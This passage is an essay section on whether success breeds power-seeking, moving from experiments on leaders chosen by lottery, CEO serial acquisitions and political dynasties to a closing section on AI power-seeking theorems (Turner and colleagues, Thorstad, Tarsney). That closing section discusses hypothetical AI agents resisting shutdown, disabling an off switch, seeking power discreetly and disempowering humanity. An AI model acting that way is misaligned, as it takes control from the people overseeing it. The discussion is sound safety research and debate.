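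The selection method made almost no difference overall. It seemed to matter only when the researchers accounted for overconfidence, which they measured as the number of questions a leader thought she had answered correctly minus the number she got right. The last two columns below show the model's predictions for leaders who overestimated their score by about four questions and those who underestimated it by about three.

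| How the group got its leader | Selfish choices, all leaders | Leaders who overestimated their score | Other leaders | Predicted, overconfident | Predicted, underconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 15 of 48 | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 | 42.3% | 14.6% |
| Lottery among all six | 14 of 48 | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 | 32.4% | 26.7% |
| Lottery among the top three | 13 of 48 | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 | 10.2% | 55.2% |

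Overconfident leaders behaved much better when they were chosen by lottery from the top three scorers on a test than when they were chosen for having the top score. Berger and colleagues concluded that combining a test with a lottery reduces hubris. But underconfident leaders behaved worse under the combined method, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Overall, the combined method produced 13 selfish leaders and the test alone produced 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

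Berger and colleagues set the underconfident leaders aside because they define hubris as something only overconfident people can show. That is consistent, but followers lose the same money however confident their leader is in her general knowledge.

### Who was chosen, or how they won?

The groups behind the main result are also small. If one more of the 25 overconfident leaders from the combined method had chosen selfishly, a simple comparison with the test winners would no longer have been statistically significant (p would have risen from 0.025 to about 0.06). The evidence was stronger (p < 0.01) in the main analysis, which used each leader's exact degree of overconfidence instead of two categories.

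A more serious problem is that the selection method was assigned at random, but overconfidence was not. Berger and colleagues asked the students to estimate their scores only after they had learned who would lead. Someone who has just learned that she did best in her group has good reason to raise her estimate, so winning may have affected which leaders counted as overconfident. If selfish people are especially quick to think better of themselves after a win, the overconfident test winners would include more selfish people, and the other test winners fewer, even if winning changed no one's decisions about money. The total number of selfish choices would then stay the same, as it roughly did in the study.

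The researchers had measured selfishness before the test, with the same kind of game that Bendahan and colleagues used, and their result remained after they adjusted for it. That makes this explanation less likely, though one decision in one game is a rough measure of selfishness. The researchers would have done better to ask for the estimates before announcing the leaders.

Leaders chosen by test had answered 15.5 questions correctly on average, compared with 12.1 for those chosen by the combined method and 11.8 for those chosen by pure lottery. Adjusting for scores didn't remove the result either, so differences in ability probably don't explain it.

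Winners of the test may have felt that they had earned more. To see if others agreed, Berger and colleagues described the three methods and the typical scores to another 168 students and asked which division was most appropriate. Only 7% approved of a selfish division by test winners, so overconfident winners were not following a widely shared view of what they deserved. They may still have believed that they deserved more, because most people are quicker to think a winner should get the prize when they are the winner.

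Under the pure lottery, 6 of the 17 overconfident leaders chose selfishly, nearly the same proportion as among the test winners. If the experience of luck makes leaders humble, the lottery should have worked best, because it chose leaders by luck alone. Berger and colleagues suggested that some low scorers abused their good luck. That is possible, but they offered this explanation only after seeing the result, and it fits poorly with their view that luck restrains people.

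There is no good explanation for the underconfident leaders either. Having expected to do badly, they may have been elated to reach the top three and felt entitled to a reward. But then underconfident people who came first should have been even more elated, and only 4 of those 20 test winners chose selfishly. Since elation explains only half of the pattern, and the other half is equally large and in the opposite direction, chance is a more plausible explanation for both.

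An experiment could separate the experience of winning from the kind of person who wins by comparing only leaders who came first in the test. Some would be appointed because they came first, and others because a draw among the top three picked them. The two groups would be equally able on average and would differ mainly in what they had been told about their success. With 48 groups for each method, the draw would pick only about 16 people who had come first, so the experiment would have to be several times larger.

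### Lotteries for choosing leaders

Choosing leaders by lot is an old practice. As Berger and colleagues recount, ancient Athens used lotteries to fill its council of 500, its courts and many of its public offices. Venice chose its doge, the head of the republic, by alternating lotteries and votes over several rounds. In 1718 the University of Basel introduced a "selection from three" for professors, because powerful families had been placing their own candidates. The professors were split into three groups by lot, each group nominated a candidate by secret ballot, and a draw decided among the three. The Coptic Church still draws its pope by lot from three candidates.

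These procedures were meant to make influence less useful for getting a post, a more practical purpose than making leaders humble. Bribing or threatening voters doesn't help a family win a fair draw. The drawback is that the best candidate may lose. Basel's system reduced this risk by first requiring candidates to prove that they were qualified, but influence could still affect who reached the final three.

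Berger and colleagues built a mathematical model of this trade-off, in which a suitably designed mixture of screening and lottery always beats screening alone. This result depends on the assumption that even a small element of chance completely removes the tendency of competition to bring out bad behaviour. The mixture then wins because an organization can remove all the additional selfishness while losing almost no ability. Their own experiment gives little support for that assumption, since the mixture lowered scores by more than three correct answers out of 30 and barely reduced selfish choices.

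How much a lottery lowers the quality of leaders also depends on the selection method it replaces. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2026), in *How do you identify a good manager?*, randomly assigned managers to teams in a laboratory and measured how much each contributed to the team's success. People who had volunteered to manage did worse than people who got the job by chance. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2024), in *How Do You Find a Good Manager?*, an earlier version of the study, attributed this partly to overconfidence, especially about social skills. So an organization that relies on volunteers might get better managers by drawing lots. It would probably do better still by testing for the right skill. In this study, skill at economic decision-making strongly predicted who managed well.

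However, a lottery among volunteers would do little to reduce the number of influence-seekers at the top, because they would still make up most of the volunteers. Drawing lots among all staff would do more, but it would pick some people who don't want the job.

A lottery among finalists would also let researchers compare winners and losers over years, instead of the minutes these experiments cover. The comparison would be fair because all the finalists wanted the post and passed the same screening. Researchers could track who later asks for more staff, seeks seats on more committees or runs for higher office, and could have both winners and losers play the Power Game after the winner's term ended. Switzerland could have provided such a comparison, but in 2021 voters rejected a campaign's proposal to draw federal judges by lot from a pool chosen by experts.

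## Does success breed the pursuit of more? Company buyers and narrow election winners

Chief executives (CEOs) who buy other companies offer a better test of the learning explanation than the experiments with appointed leaders, in which people had no chance to learn from success. CEOs find out within days what investors think of a purchase, and many later buy again. If success teaches people to seek more influence, CEOs whose first purchase went well should be more willing than others to make a second.

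### Buying a company as a way to gain influence

A CEO who buys a company gains control of its staff, property and budget. She often earns more too, because larger companies tend to pay their CEOs more. One large acquisition can add thousands of staff, whereas the purchasing manager took fifteen years to go from six to forty. Acquisitions are also easy to study, because publicly traded companies normally announce large ones but not new committee seats.

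But a CEO who buys a company isn't always seeking influence, because the job may require the purchase. A drug company whose main patents are about to expire may need a rival's new drugs, whoever is in charge. A CEO may also buy a company purely because she expects it to make money for shareholders, in which case the extra control is a side effect. Researchers rarely know a CEO's motives, so many look at shareholders' returns instead. A CEO who keeps making purchases that lose her shareholders money is either gaining something they aren't, such as control or pay, or overestimating what the purchases are worth.

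To estimate what shareholders gained or lost, researchers usually take the change in the buyer's share price over the few days around the announcement and subtract the change they would have expected given how the whole market moved. If the shares fall by 1% when the market's rise would normally have lifted them by 0.5%, the "abnormal return" is −1.5%. This measures what investors think of the purchase at the time, and they may be wrong.

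### First purchases and later ones

Billett and Qian (2008), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?*, tracked individual CEOs' acquisitions over their careers, using deals in which one American public company bought another. Their sample ended in 2002 and began in 1980 according to Newswise's *Researchers Link Questionable Mergers to CEO Arrogance*, but in 1985 according to the summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS (2008). Such deals totaled $3.7 trillion between 1985 and 2002.

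A CEO's first acquisition had essentially no effect on the buying company's value. Later acquisitions lowered it by 1.5% on average, or $150 million for a company worth $10 billion. CEOs whose earlier acquisitions had gone better were more likely to buy again, but their earlier success didn't reduce the losses on later acquisitions. CEOs also bought more of their own company's shares, net of sales, before later acquisitions than before their first.

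Billett and Qian concluded that success had made these CEOs overconfident. People tend to credit good results to their own ability and underestimate luck, a habit psychologists call self-attribution bias. In the years after a purchase, some companies' share prices did better and others did worse, and Billett and Qian thought this was probably due to chance. A CEO whose purchase turned out well by luck would conclude that she was good at buying companies and buy another, expecting to do well again.

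*Board Overconfidence in Mergers & Acquisitions* (Kind and Twardawski, 2016) cites a 1975 experiment in which Ellen Langer and Jane Roth asked students to predict coin tosses and secretly fixed how often they were right. All the students got the same number right, but those who were right mostly at the beginning thought they were better at predicting. Differences in skill can't explain this, because the experimenters decided who had early success. The students gained no influence, though, so the experiment shows only that early luck can change what people believe about themselves.

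### A mistaken belief or an appetite for control?

The learning explanation predicts that successful buyers will buy again, and *Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?* reports that they do. But Billett and Qian attribute this to a change in what the CEO believes rather than what she wants. She still buys companies to make money for her shareholders, but she now overestimates her chances. She would stop if someone convinced her that her first deal had been lucky, whereas a CEO who had come to enjoy taking over companies would look for another reason to continue.

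The share purchases suggest that these CEOs mistakenly believe their deals will benefit the company. A CEO who knows that a deal will hurt her company has no reason to put more of her own money into its shares beforehand. Newswise describes these CEOs as having no sinister motives, since they often believe that they are acting in their shareholders' interests. However, *CEOs' zeal for acquisitions flags when their own money is at stake* (Freeman News, 2010) describes research led by Cynthia Devers in which CEOs did not seem eager to leave their own money at risk once they had announced a deal. Both findings can be true, because one covers the period before the announcement and the other the period after it. Together they suggest that many CEOs are less sure of their acquisitions than their earlier share purchases imply.

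An executive could also want control and sincerely believe in her acquisitions. If she enjoys running a larger company, she will easily believe that the next acquisition is a good idea, and she may buy shares because of that belief.

Success can also lead to more purchases without changing the CEO. After a good deal, her company's shares are worth more, which helps her buy again because companies often pay for acquisitions in shares. Her board also trusts her more. After a bad deal, the board may refuse the next one or replace her. These position effects and selection would produce the same link between a good first deal and a second.

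Boards matter because large acquisitions usually need their approval, and directors may have the same bias as CEOs. Kind and Twardawski studied 468 acquisitions by American companies between 2009 and 2013. They inferred directors' overconfidence from their recent experience of deals, including those at other companies where they were executives or directors. The buyer's abnormal return was 1.9 percentage points lower with a board at the 75th percentile of this measure than with one at the 25th, and the effect remained after they adjusted for the CEO's own overconfidence. This result shows that boards with this kind of experience make worse purchases, but not that overconfidence is the reason. As evidence for that explanation, they cited the fact that such directors also bought more shares before deals, but the correlation was only 0.11.

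Kind and Twardawski give the example of Hewlett-Packard, where Mark Hurd had made several acquisitions in a year before the company replaced him in 2010. The interim CEO, Cathie Lesjak, had never made an acquisition as CEO. Two months later, Hewlett-Packard announced that it was buying the data-storage company 3PAR, and Hewlett-Packard's value fell by 4.3%. In the half-year before the announcement, Lesjak had sold 10,050 of her shares, while nine directors had bought 41,448 between them. The directors seem to have wanted the deal more than she did, but a researcher counting CEOs' acquisitions would still attribute it to her.

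### Why later purchases might do worse anyway

CEOs may buy the best targets first. If three companies are for sale, and buying them would add 3%, 1% and nothing to the buyer's value, a sensible CEO starts with the first, and her returns fall from deal to deal even though she hasn't changed. But she has no reason to buy a fourth company that would cost her shareholders money. Running out of good targets can explain why later purchases do worse than first ones, but not why they lose 1.5% on average.

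Experience can lower returns too. *Learning, hubris and corporate serial acquisitions* (Aktas, de Bodt and Roll, 2009) uses a theoretical model to show that rational CEOs who learn from their deals should have declining returns, so a decline alone doesn't prove hubris. For example, a first-time buyer who is unsure what a company is worth may bid low for fear of overpaying. With practice she values companies more accurately and can safely bid more, so she wins more often but keeps less of the gain from each deal. As with running out of targets, this should lower her shareholders' gain towards zero but not below it, unless she gets something from the purchase that they don't.

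In a related paper, *Corporate serial acquisitions*, the same three researchers found that returns fell on average from deal to deal, but the fall came from the CEOs who were more likely to be rational. Returns rose among those likely to have hubris, and the difference between the groups was significant. If success feeds overconfidence, and overconfidence ruins later deals, the decline should have been steepest among the CEOs with hubris. This is probably the hardest result for Billett and Qian to explain, although it depends on how well the researchers could tell the two groups apart.

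Another possibility is that frequent buyers were worse at acquisitions from the start. Suppose ten CEOs choose carefully, make one purchase each and gain 1.5% on it. Another ten make four purchases each and lose 1.5% on every one. The twenty first deals average zero, and the thirty later deals, all by the second group, average −1.5%. These averages match Billett and Qian's, although no CEO in the example has learned anything or become more confident. Comparing each CEO's later deals with her own first one would test this explanation.

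However, this mixture doesn't fit another of Billett and Qian's results. In the example, the CEOs with bad first deals are the ones who keep buying, but Billett and Qian found that good results made another purchase more likely. A mixture of good and bad buyers could still be part of the explanation if boards also held back CEOs who had just lost money.

The mixture of buyers matters in practice. Golubov, Yawson and Zhang (2015), in *Extraordinary acquirers*, found that the buyer's identity explained as much of the variation in returns as all the measured characteristics of companies and deals combined. A buyer at the 75th percentile had returns over 6 percentage points higher per deal than one at the 25th. *Bidder-Specific Synergies and the Evolution of Acquirer Returns* reports that the mixture has changed over time. The part of returns specific to each buyer declined on average, offsetting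 a rise common to buyers.

If some buyers are reliably good at acquisitions, a CEO who buys again after a success may be reasoning correctly. Researchers disagree about whether the skill belongs to the CEO or the company. Jaffe, Pedersen and Voetmann (2014) found that good results persisted only while the same CEO stayed, and concluded that the skill was the CEO's. Golubov and colleagues found that good results persisted under different CEOs, mainly among the best buyers. If the skill belongs to the company, a new CEO can make good acquisitions there without ever having been rewarded for one.

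Finally, investors may have seen the purchase coming. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that a CEO with a good record will buy another company, and expect the deal to add 2% to her company's value. The share price already includes an expected gain of 1.6%. If she then announces a deal worth only 1%, the price falls by 0.6%, even though shareholders are better off than they would have been without the deal. Billett and Qian themselves found signs that investors anticipate further deals from a CEO's history. Tunyi (2020), in *Revisiting acquirer returns*, found that earlier studies seem to have understated buyers' gains for this reason.

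Anticipation can't easily explain an average loss, though. If investors' expectations were right on average, announcing a deal that adds 2% to the company's value, and that they thought 80% likely, would still raise the share price by 0.4%. Good deals could lower the price by an average of 1.5% only if investors kept expecting too much from the same kind of CEO.

### How chance can look like harmful learning

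People who get an extreme result tend to get a more ordinary one next time, because the first was partly luck. This is called *regression to the mean*. Suppose 100 CEOs each buy two companies. Each purchase is worth −1% on average, and luck adds or subtracts 4 percentage points with equal probability.

| | Average first purchase | Average second purchase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 CEOs with good luck the first time | +3% | −1% | −4 points |
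| 50 CEOs with bad luck the first time | −5% | −1% | +4 points |
| All 100 | −1% | −1% | None |

Nobody in the example has changed, and luck is equally likely to help either group the second time. But a researcher who followed the first group would see successful buyers turn into poor ones and might conclude that success had made them careless. The second group would seem to have learned from failure.

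Real CEOs also differ in skill, which weakens the effect without removing it. In the simplest case,

$$E(R_2 \mid R_1) = \mu + \rho\,(R_1 - \mu)$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are a CEO's first and second returns, $\mu$ is the average return for all CEOs, and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in returns that comes from lasting differences in skill. If $\mu$ is −1% and $\rho$ is a quarter, a CEO who made 3% the first time can expect −1 + 0.25 × 4, or 0%, the second time, which is above average but 3 points below her first return.

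According to Billett and Qian, successful CEOs also make this mistake when they see the 3% and expect to repeat it. So does a board that approves a purchase because the last one went well. INFORMS reports that Billett and Qian advise boards to judge every deal on its own merits.

Regression to the mean can explain why CEOs whose earlier deals succeeded still had losses later. It can't explain the difference between first and later purchases, because Billett and Qian's average for first deals includes both lucky and unlucky CEOs. In the table, the average for all 100 CEOs stays the same. If all CEOs' first deals average zero and only luck affects the results, later deals should also average zero.

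It may also explain part of the hubris result. If the CEOs whom Aktas and colleagues classed as likely to have hubris started with unusually bad deals, their later returns would have been higher even if they had learned nothing.

### Overconfident from the start

Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate treated overconfidence as a trait of the CEO rather than a result of past deals. They classed CEOs as overconfident if they kept stock options (rights to buy the company's shares at a fixed price) until shortly before the options expired, even though using them earlier would have brought a good profit. Most people would take the profit earlier, because their jobs already depend on the company. According to Kind and Twardawski, overconfident CEOs bought companies more often, paid more for them and got worse reactions from investors.

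If these CEOs were overconfident before they made any deals, learning isn't needed to explain Billett and Qian's pattern. Overconfident CEOs would make more of the later purchases, as in the example of the twenty CEOs, and would buy more shares in their own companies. But the measure can't distinguish CEOs who were overconfident all along from those who became so as their share price rose. Options are worth a good profit only if the share price has risen, so every CEO the measure classes as overconfident has already had some success, or at least some luck.

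Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, compared the option measure with detailed assessments of CEOs' personalities. CEOs who held on to their options had many of the traits psychologists associate with overconfidence, so the measure seems to capture something about personality. These CEOs also had less general ability, so some of their bad acquisitions may have come from poor judgment about companies rather than overconfidence.

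Overconfident CEOs sometimes make better acquisitions. Xu, Haleblian and colleagues, in *When Overconfident CEOs Deliver Higher Returns* (2026), studied acquisition waves, periods when many companies make acquisitions. Overconfident CEOs earned higher returns because they moved earlier in a wave, while the best opportunities were still open. A CEO who waits for more information may find that a competitor has bought the company she wanted.

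This makes returns a poor test of whether a CEO is overconfident. Bold buying makes money in a wave but loses it in quiet times, so a study's average return depends on how many waves it covers. The result also fits into the learning explanation. A CEO who buys quickly during a wave gets a real reward for it, and may keep buying quickly after the wave has passed. Her later losses would then come from a habit that used to work, even if she never mistook luck for skill. Nobody seems to have checked whether CEOs who did well in a wave buy more after it ends.

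A prior trait may also determine how strongly success affects someone. Steimer (2025), in *Why narcissistic CEOs take bigger risks when business is booming*, summarizes research that found narcissistic CEOs take larger risks when their companies are doing well. If so, overconfidence in CEOs may depend on both the trait and their success. An organization could promote people with this trait and then bring it out by letting them succeed.

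### Narrow election winners

A good first acquisition can be a sign of skill, a well-run company or a supportive board, so these studies can't show what success alone does to a CEO. Bidding contests that either side could have won would give a better comparison, but the winner ends up with a larger company and often more debt, and both affect whether she can bid again.

Very close elections are more like a lottery. A candidate who wins by a few votes is probably no more talented or ambitious than one who loses by a few, and rain in one town could have reversed the result. In *Political Dynasties*, Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Snyder (2009) used such elections to test whether holding power brings more power to a politician's family. Their data covered every member of the US Congress from 1789 to 1996, including family ties.

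About 9.5% of legislators who served more than one term later had a relative enter Congress, compared with 6.9% of those who served only one. This doesn't show that power was the cause, because a talented family might produce both long careers and successful nephews. Dal Bó and colleagues set out the problem in an equation for the power that a successor in the family attains:

$$y^s = \alpha + \beta\delta k + \beta\gamma y + \upsilon^s$$

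Here $y$ is the power the first politician held, $k$ is her "political capital", which includes anything that helps a person gain power, from talent to a familiar name, and $\beta$ is how much power a unit of it brings. $\delta$ is how much of this capital her family inherits whatever happens in her career. The important term is $\gamma$, which is how much holding power adds to what the family inherits. The constant $\alpha$ is the same for everyone, and $\upsilon^s$ is luck. Powerful families will persist even if $\gamma$ is zero, as long as $\delta$ is positive. But narrow winners and narrow losers should have the same $k$ on average and differ only in $y$, so a gap between their families is evidence that $\gamma$ is above zero.

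The researchers studied members of the House of Representatives seeking a second term. They left out those who already had relatives in Congress, those who died in office and those born after 1910, whose families had less time to follow them.

| Margin of victory or defeat | Narrow winners | With a relative who later entered Congress | Narrow losers | With a relative who later entered Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
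| Under 2.5% of the vote | 267 | 8.2% | 253 | 3.6% |
| Under 5% of the vote | 591 | 7.8% | 475 | 4.0% |

In the closest elections, winning roughly doubled the chance that a relative would follow. Only about 22 winners and 9 losers had a relative follow them, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about half a percentage point to nine points. Winners and losers were similar in age, education and occupation. Losers were more likely to have held public office before Congress (87% against 79%), but one difference among a dozen characteristics could easily arise by chance.

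Dal Bó and colleagues then checked the result another way. In some years voters turn against a party throughout a state, and a new member loses for reasons that have little to do with her or her family. So they used the reelection rate of other legislators from the same party, state and year to predict who would get a second term. The estimated effect was similar, at 5.5 percentage points, but less certain.

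### Running again

The learning explanation predicts that narrow winners will want office more than narrow losers do. The obvious test is who runs in later elections. Sitting members of the House usually run again, while only some of the narrow losers ran again and returned to Congress.

That gap is weak evidence of what either group wants. The winner has an office, a staff and regular newspaper coverage, and her party will normally support her. The loser has to raise money without any of these and will probably face the person who beat him. He may want the seat just as much but think he can't win. Some losers ran again even though defeat is a punishment, which fits a prior drive better than simple learning. But they had also won once before and may have been acting on that experience.

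The comparison also can't test the effect of gaining power for the first time, because everyone in the sample had already served a term. Winners and losers differ only in how long they held power. If people acquire most of their taste for office in the first few months, both groups would already have it.

### A family appetite or a famous name?

The results for relatives avoid some of these problems, since a nephew who enters Congress twenty years later isn't defending a seat he already holds. He might have developed a taste for politics by watching his uncle enjoy it, but he might also benefit from his uncle's name, money or friends in the party. In the equation, $\gamma$ includes all of these effects.

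Dal Bó and colleagues doubted that relatives had learned to want office. Members of political families were about 6 percentage points less likely than other legislators to have held a public post before Congress, but they should have been more likely if growing up near power gave people a vocation for public service. They were also more likely to represent the state where they were born, where a family name and local contacts are most useful. They were less common in states where the two main parties were evenly matched, perhaps because a party that is sure to win is freer to favour its friends. In a simple projection, perfectly even competition everywhere would have cut the share of legislators from political families from 7.7% to 4.7%.

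The evidence that family names and contacts matter is stronger than the evidence against an appetite for power. Someone with a famous surname who badly wants power doesn't need to start on the town council, so a lack of earlier posts may only mean that she skipped them. Members of political families were also more likely to enter Congress through the Senate, the smaller and more prestigious chamber, which either good contacts or great ambition could explain. Once in Congress, they didn't stay noticeably longer than others, which is weak evidence against an unusually strong appetite for office.

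A more basic difficulty is that the records include relatives who reached Congress but not those who stood and lost. As with promotions, the winners' relatives may have tried more often, or succeeded more often when they tried. If 10% of narrow winners and 10% of narrow losers had a relative who later stood, and 82% of the winners' relatives and 36% of the losers' relatives succeeded, the figures would match those in the table even though the two sets of relatives were equally keen to stand. The figures would also be the same if the winners' relatives stood more often but had the same chance of winning. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to count the failed candidates as well, ideally in elections where voters did not know the family name.

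Researchers found a similar effect when they made the same comparison in the Philippines, but in Britain, members of Parliament who narrowly won reelection were no more likely than narrow losers to start a political dynasty. If relatives learned to want power by living close to it, the effect should have appeared in Britain too. The value of a family name or contact depends much more than such learning does on how a country's parties choose candidates and how its voters decide between them.

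## Would an agent without inherited motives seek power? The theorems and the objections

Everyone in the studies so far, from the students who paid for power to the CEOs who bought companies, had ancestors who competed for status, and an AI agent has no such ancestors. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article, that it would therefore have no reason to take over. Intelligence is only a means of reaching goals, they wrote, and it no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. People expect intelligent machines to be domineering because intelligence helped our primate ancestors win social dominance and leave more offspring. Zador and LeCun also argued that animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI systems never went through, so AI systems can be intelligent without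 one.

Zador and LeCun supported this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either. These examples are good evidence that an intelligent animal needn't seek dominance, but weaker evidence about AI, because an agent with no inherited drive for influence could still seek it as a means to its other goals.

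The AI researcher Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. Money, information and computing power would likewise help with many goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this *instrumental convergence*, meaning that some subgoals are useful for almost any final goal. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith applied the idea to power, arguing that capable agents that plan will by default have reasons to gain and keep it.

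LeCun replied, in a public debate with Russell and others, that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. That is true for a single cup, but not for a robot whose job is to keep an office supplied. He also thought that anyone able to build a superintelligent machine would know not to give it an open-ended goal without safeguards, but this depends on how well developers can control what goals an agent ends up with.

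### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned the informal argument into a theorem. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one lasting outcome, or stay on and choose among three others, A, B and C. We don't know what the agent's reward favours, so we draw a reward for each of the four outcomes independently from the same distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutting down is best one time in four and staying on is best three times in four. The agent needn't value survival for this to hold, because staying on is the only way to reach three of the four outcomes.

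The theorem holds even if the rewards aren't drawn independently. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and shutting down gets the 10 in only six of them. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" rewards favour staying on, they mean most of these rearrangements.

The result requires a symmetry in which the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one. In the example, swapping the labels "off" and "A" turns the agent's only option after shutting down, remaining off, into one of its options after staying on, remaining at A. So for every assignment of rewards that makes shutting down best, swapping the rewards for "off" and "A" gives an assignment that makes staying on best. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so shutting down can't be best in more than half of the cases. Real environments seldom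 have such exact symmetry, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance events can break it.

They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well the agent could do on average across many possible rewards:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E_R\!\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the agent's present state, and $V^*_R$ is the most reward it could collect from there onwards if its reward function were $R$. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is how much each step counts compared with the one before. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't change where it already is, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If the rewards in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. Being on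 has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. (This 3/4 is an amount of reward, and it equals the chance that staying on is best only because the rewards are spread evenly.)

Agents don't always seek power in this sense, though it may seem true by definition that they do. In an environment that Turner and colleagues constructed, one route keeps three outcomes open and the other leads more directly to two of them. The first route has more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is a detour unless the third outcome is the best one, so it is the right choice only one time in three.

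### Agents that don't choose perfectly

The original theorem covers only agents that always act optimally, which no trained agent does in a complicated environment. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replaced optimality with a weaker condition. They call an agent's way of deciding *retargetable* if changing its settings, such as the rewards it receives, can switch its choice from one set of outcomes to another.

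Their example is the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three outcomes: a ghost kills the player, or the player gets a cherry or an apple. Suppose that death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, so the agent walks into the ghost. Swapping the values of death and the cherry makes it go for the cherry, and swapping those of death and the apple makes it go for the apple. Each setting that leads to death therefore has two partners that lead to survival. In general, if $A$ and $B$ are two sets of outcomes and each setting that favours $A$ has $n$ partners of its own that favour $B$, then

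$$\#\{\text{settings that favour } B\} \;\ge\; n \times \#\{\text{settings that favour } A\}$$

In Pac-Man, $n$ is 2, and in the shutdown example it is 3. The agent doesn't have to be clever to satisfy the condition. A program that walks into the ghost when a dial is set to 1 and avoids it at any setting from 2 to 6 qualifies, but one that walks into the ghost at every setting doesn't.

Turner and Tadepalli also looked at Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game with many rooms. DQN, an older learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards can redirect it to anything outside. A better algorithm can learn to fetch a sword from another room. If it stays in the first room because the key there is worth more than the sword, swapping their values will make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable,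 because developers want methods that work for many tasks. If so, the tendency to seek power should grow as training improves.

### Developers don't draw goals at random

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticized these theorems since 2024. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

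He makes a similar point using his own values. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values helping her most. By the arithmetic of the shutdown example, 18 of the 24 ways to rearrange his values would make him prefer a crime. This doesn't mean he was lucky not to become a criminal, because his upbringing didn't shuffle his values, just as training doesn't shuffle an AI agent's values.

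This seems right, so "three times in four" is not a forecast about any real agent. Turner and colleagues had already noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

A better reply is that developers may choose goals that favour power more than randomly chosen goals would. People build agents to do useful work, and an agent that is switched off can do almost none. A company that trains an agent to run a warehouse or make money has picked a goal that resources help achieve. Richard Ngo and colleagues warn in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) that because power-seeking often leads to results that score well, penalizing it whenever someone notices might only teach the agent to seek power discreetly.

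A second reply is that the theorems need only show that developers can't assume an agent is safe until they have checked, even if the theorems don't give an accurate probability that it will seek power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. But Tarsney is also unsure how hard it will be to train such tendencies away.

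Thorstad is more optimistic, partly because language models understand moral rules and instructions far better than the simple agents in older examples of training gone wrong. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already well behind the best, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This shows that the model could identify what people would object to. It is weak evidence about what an agent would do during a long task, when the conflict is less obvious and nobody has asked about it, and only measurements of trained models can settle that question.

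### Counting sheep in Dreamland

Thorstad's most inventive objection is a thought experiment in which developers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does nothing except count sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but never leave Dreamland. If there are six of them, the agent in our example has nine possible outcomes instead of four, and six are in Dreamland. By the same counting as before, going to Dreamland is best two times in three. Developers could apparently make an agent harmless by adding more of these states.

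A defender of the theorem could accept this, but then the danger has an easy fix. Or she could object that any sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad sympathizes with this objection but thinks it undermines the original theorem too. If six states can amount to one, we can't infer much about what an agent will prefer from the number of states, or from the fact that shutdown is only one.

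The coffee robot still has a reason to stay on, because it can't deliver coffee while it is off or in Dreamland. The informal argument for instrumental convergence therefore survives Thorstad's objection, but only because we know that the robot's goal is to deliver coffee, whereas the theorem was supposed to apply even when we don't know the agent's goal.

### Having options and controlling people

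Power in these theorems also differs from influence over people. If the purchasing manager learns Spanish, she can pursue more goals, so she has more power in Turner and colleagues' sense, but she hasn't gained control over any person, budget or decision. Thorstad points out that an agent could equally seek this kind of power to save whales. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but acknowledged that they didn't yet understand when power-seeking agents would disempower others.

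Taking control from people can even reduce an agent's options. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that an agent that disempowered humanity would have fewer others to interact with. Tarsney gives an example in which one person's power doesn't reduce anyone else's. Several friends are ordering a pizza, and each is so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for, so all of them have complete power over the pizza at once.

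Tarsney thinks that this harmony depends on people being willing to defer. When agents want different things and none will defer, one can be sure of getting what it wants only if the others can't stop it. In the clearest case, a person wants to switch the robot off and the robot disables the switch, keeping its own options open by taking the decision away from that person. This is influence-seeking in the ordinary sense, and it requires neither hostility nor a desire to be in charge. It is much less clear whether the robot would also want control over matters unrelated to its coffee deliveries.

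### How far unknown goals allow predictions

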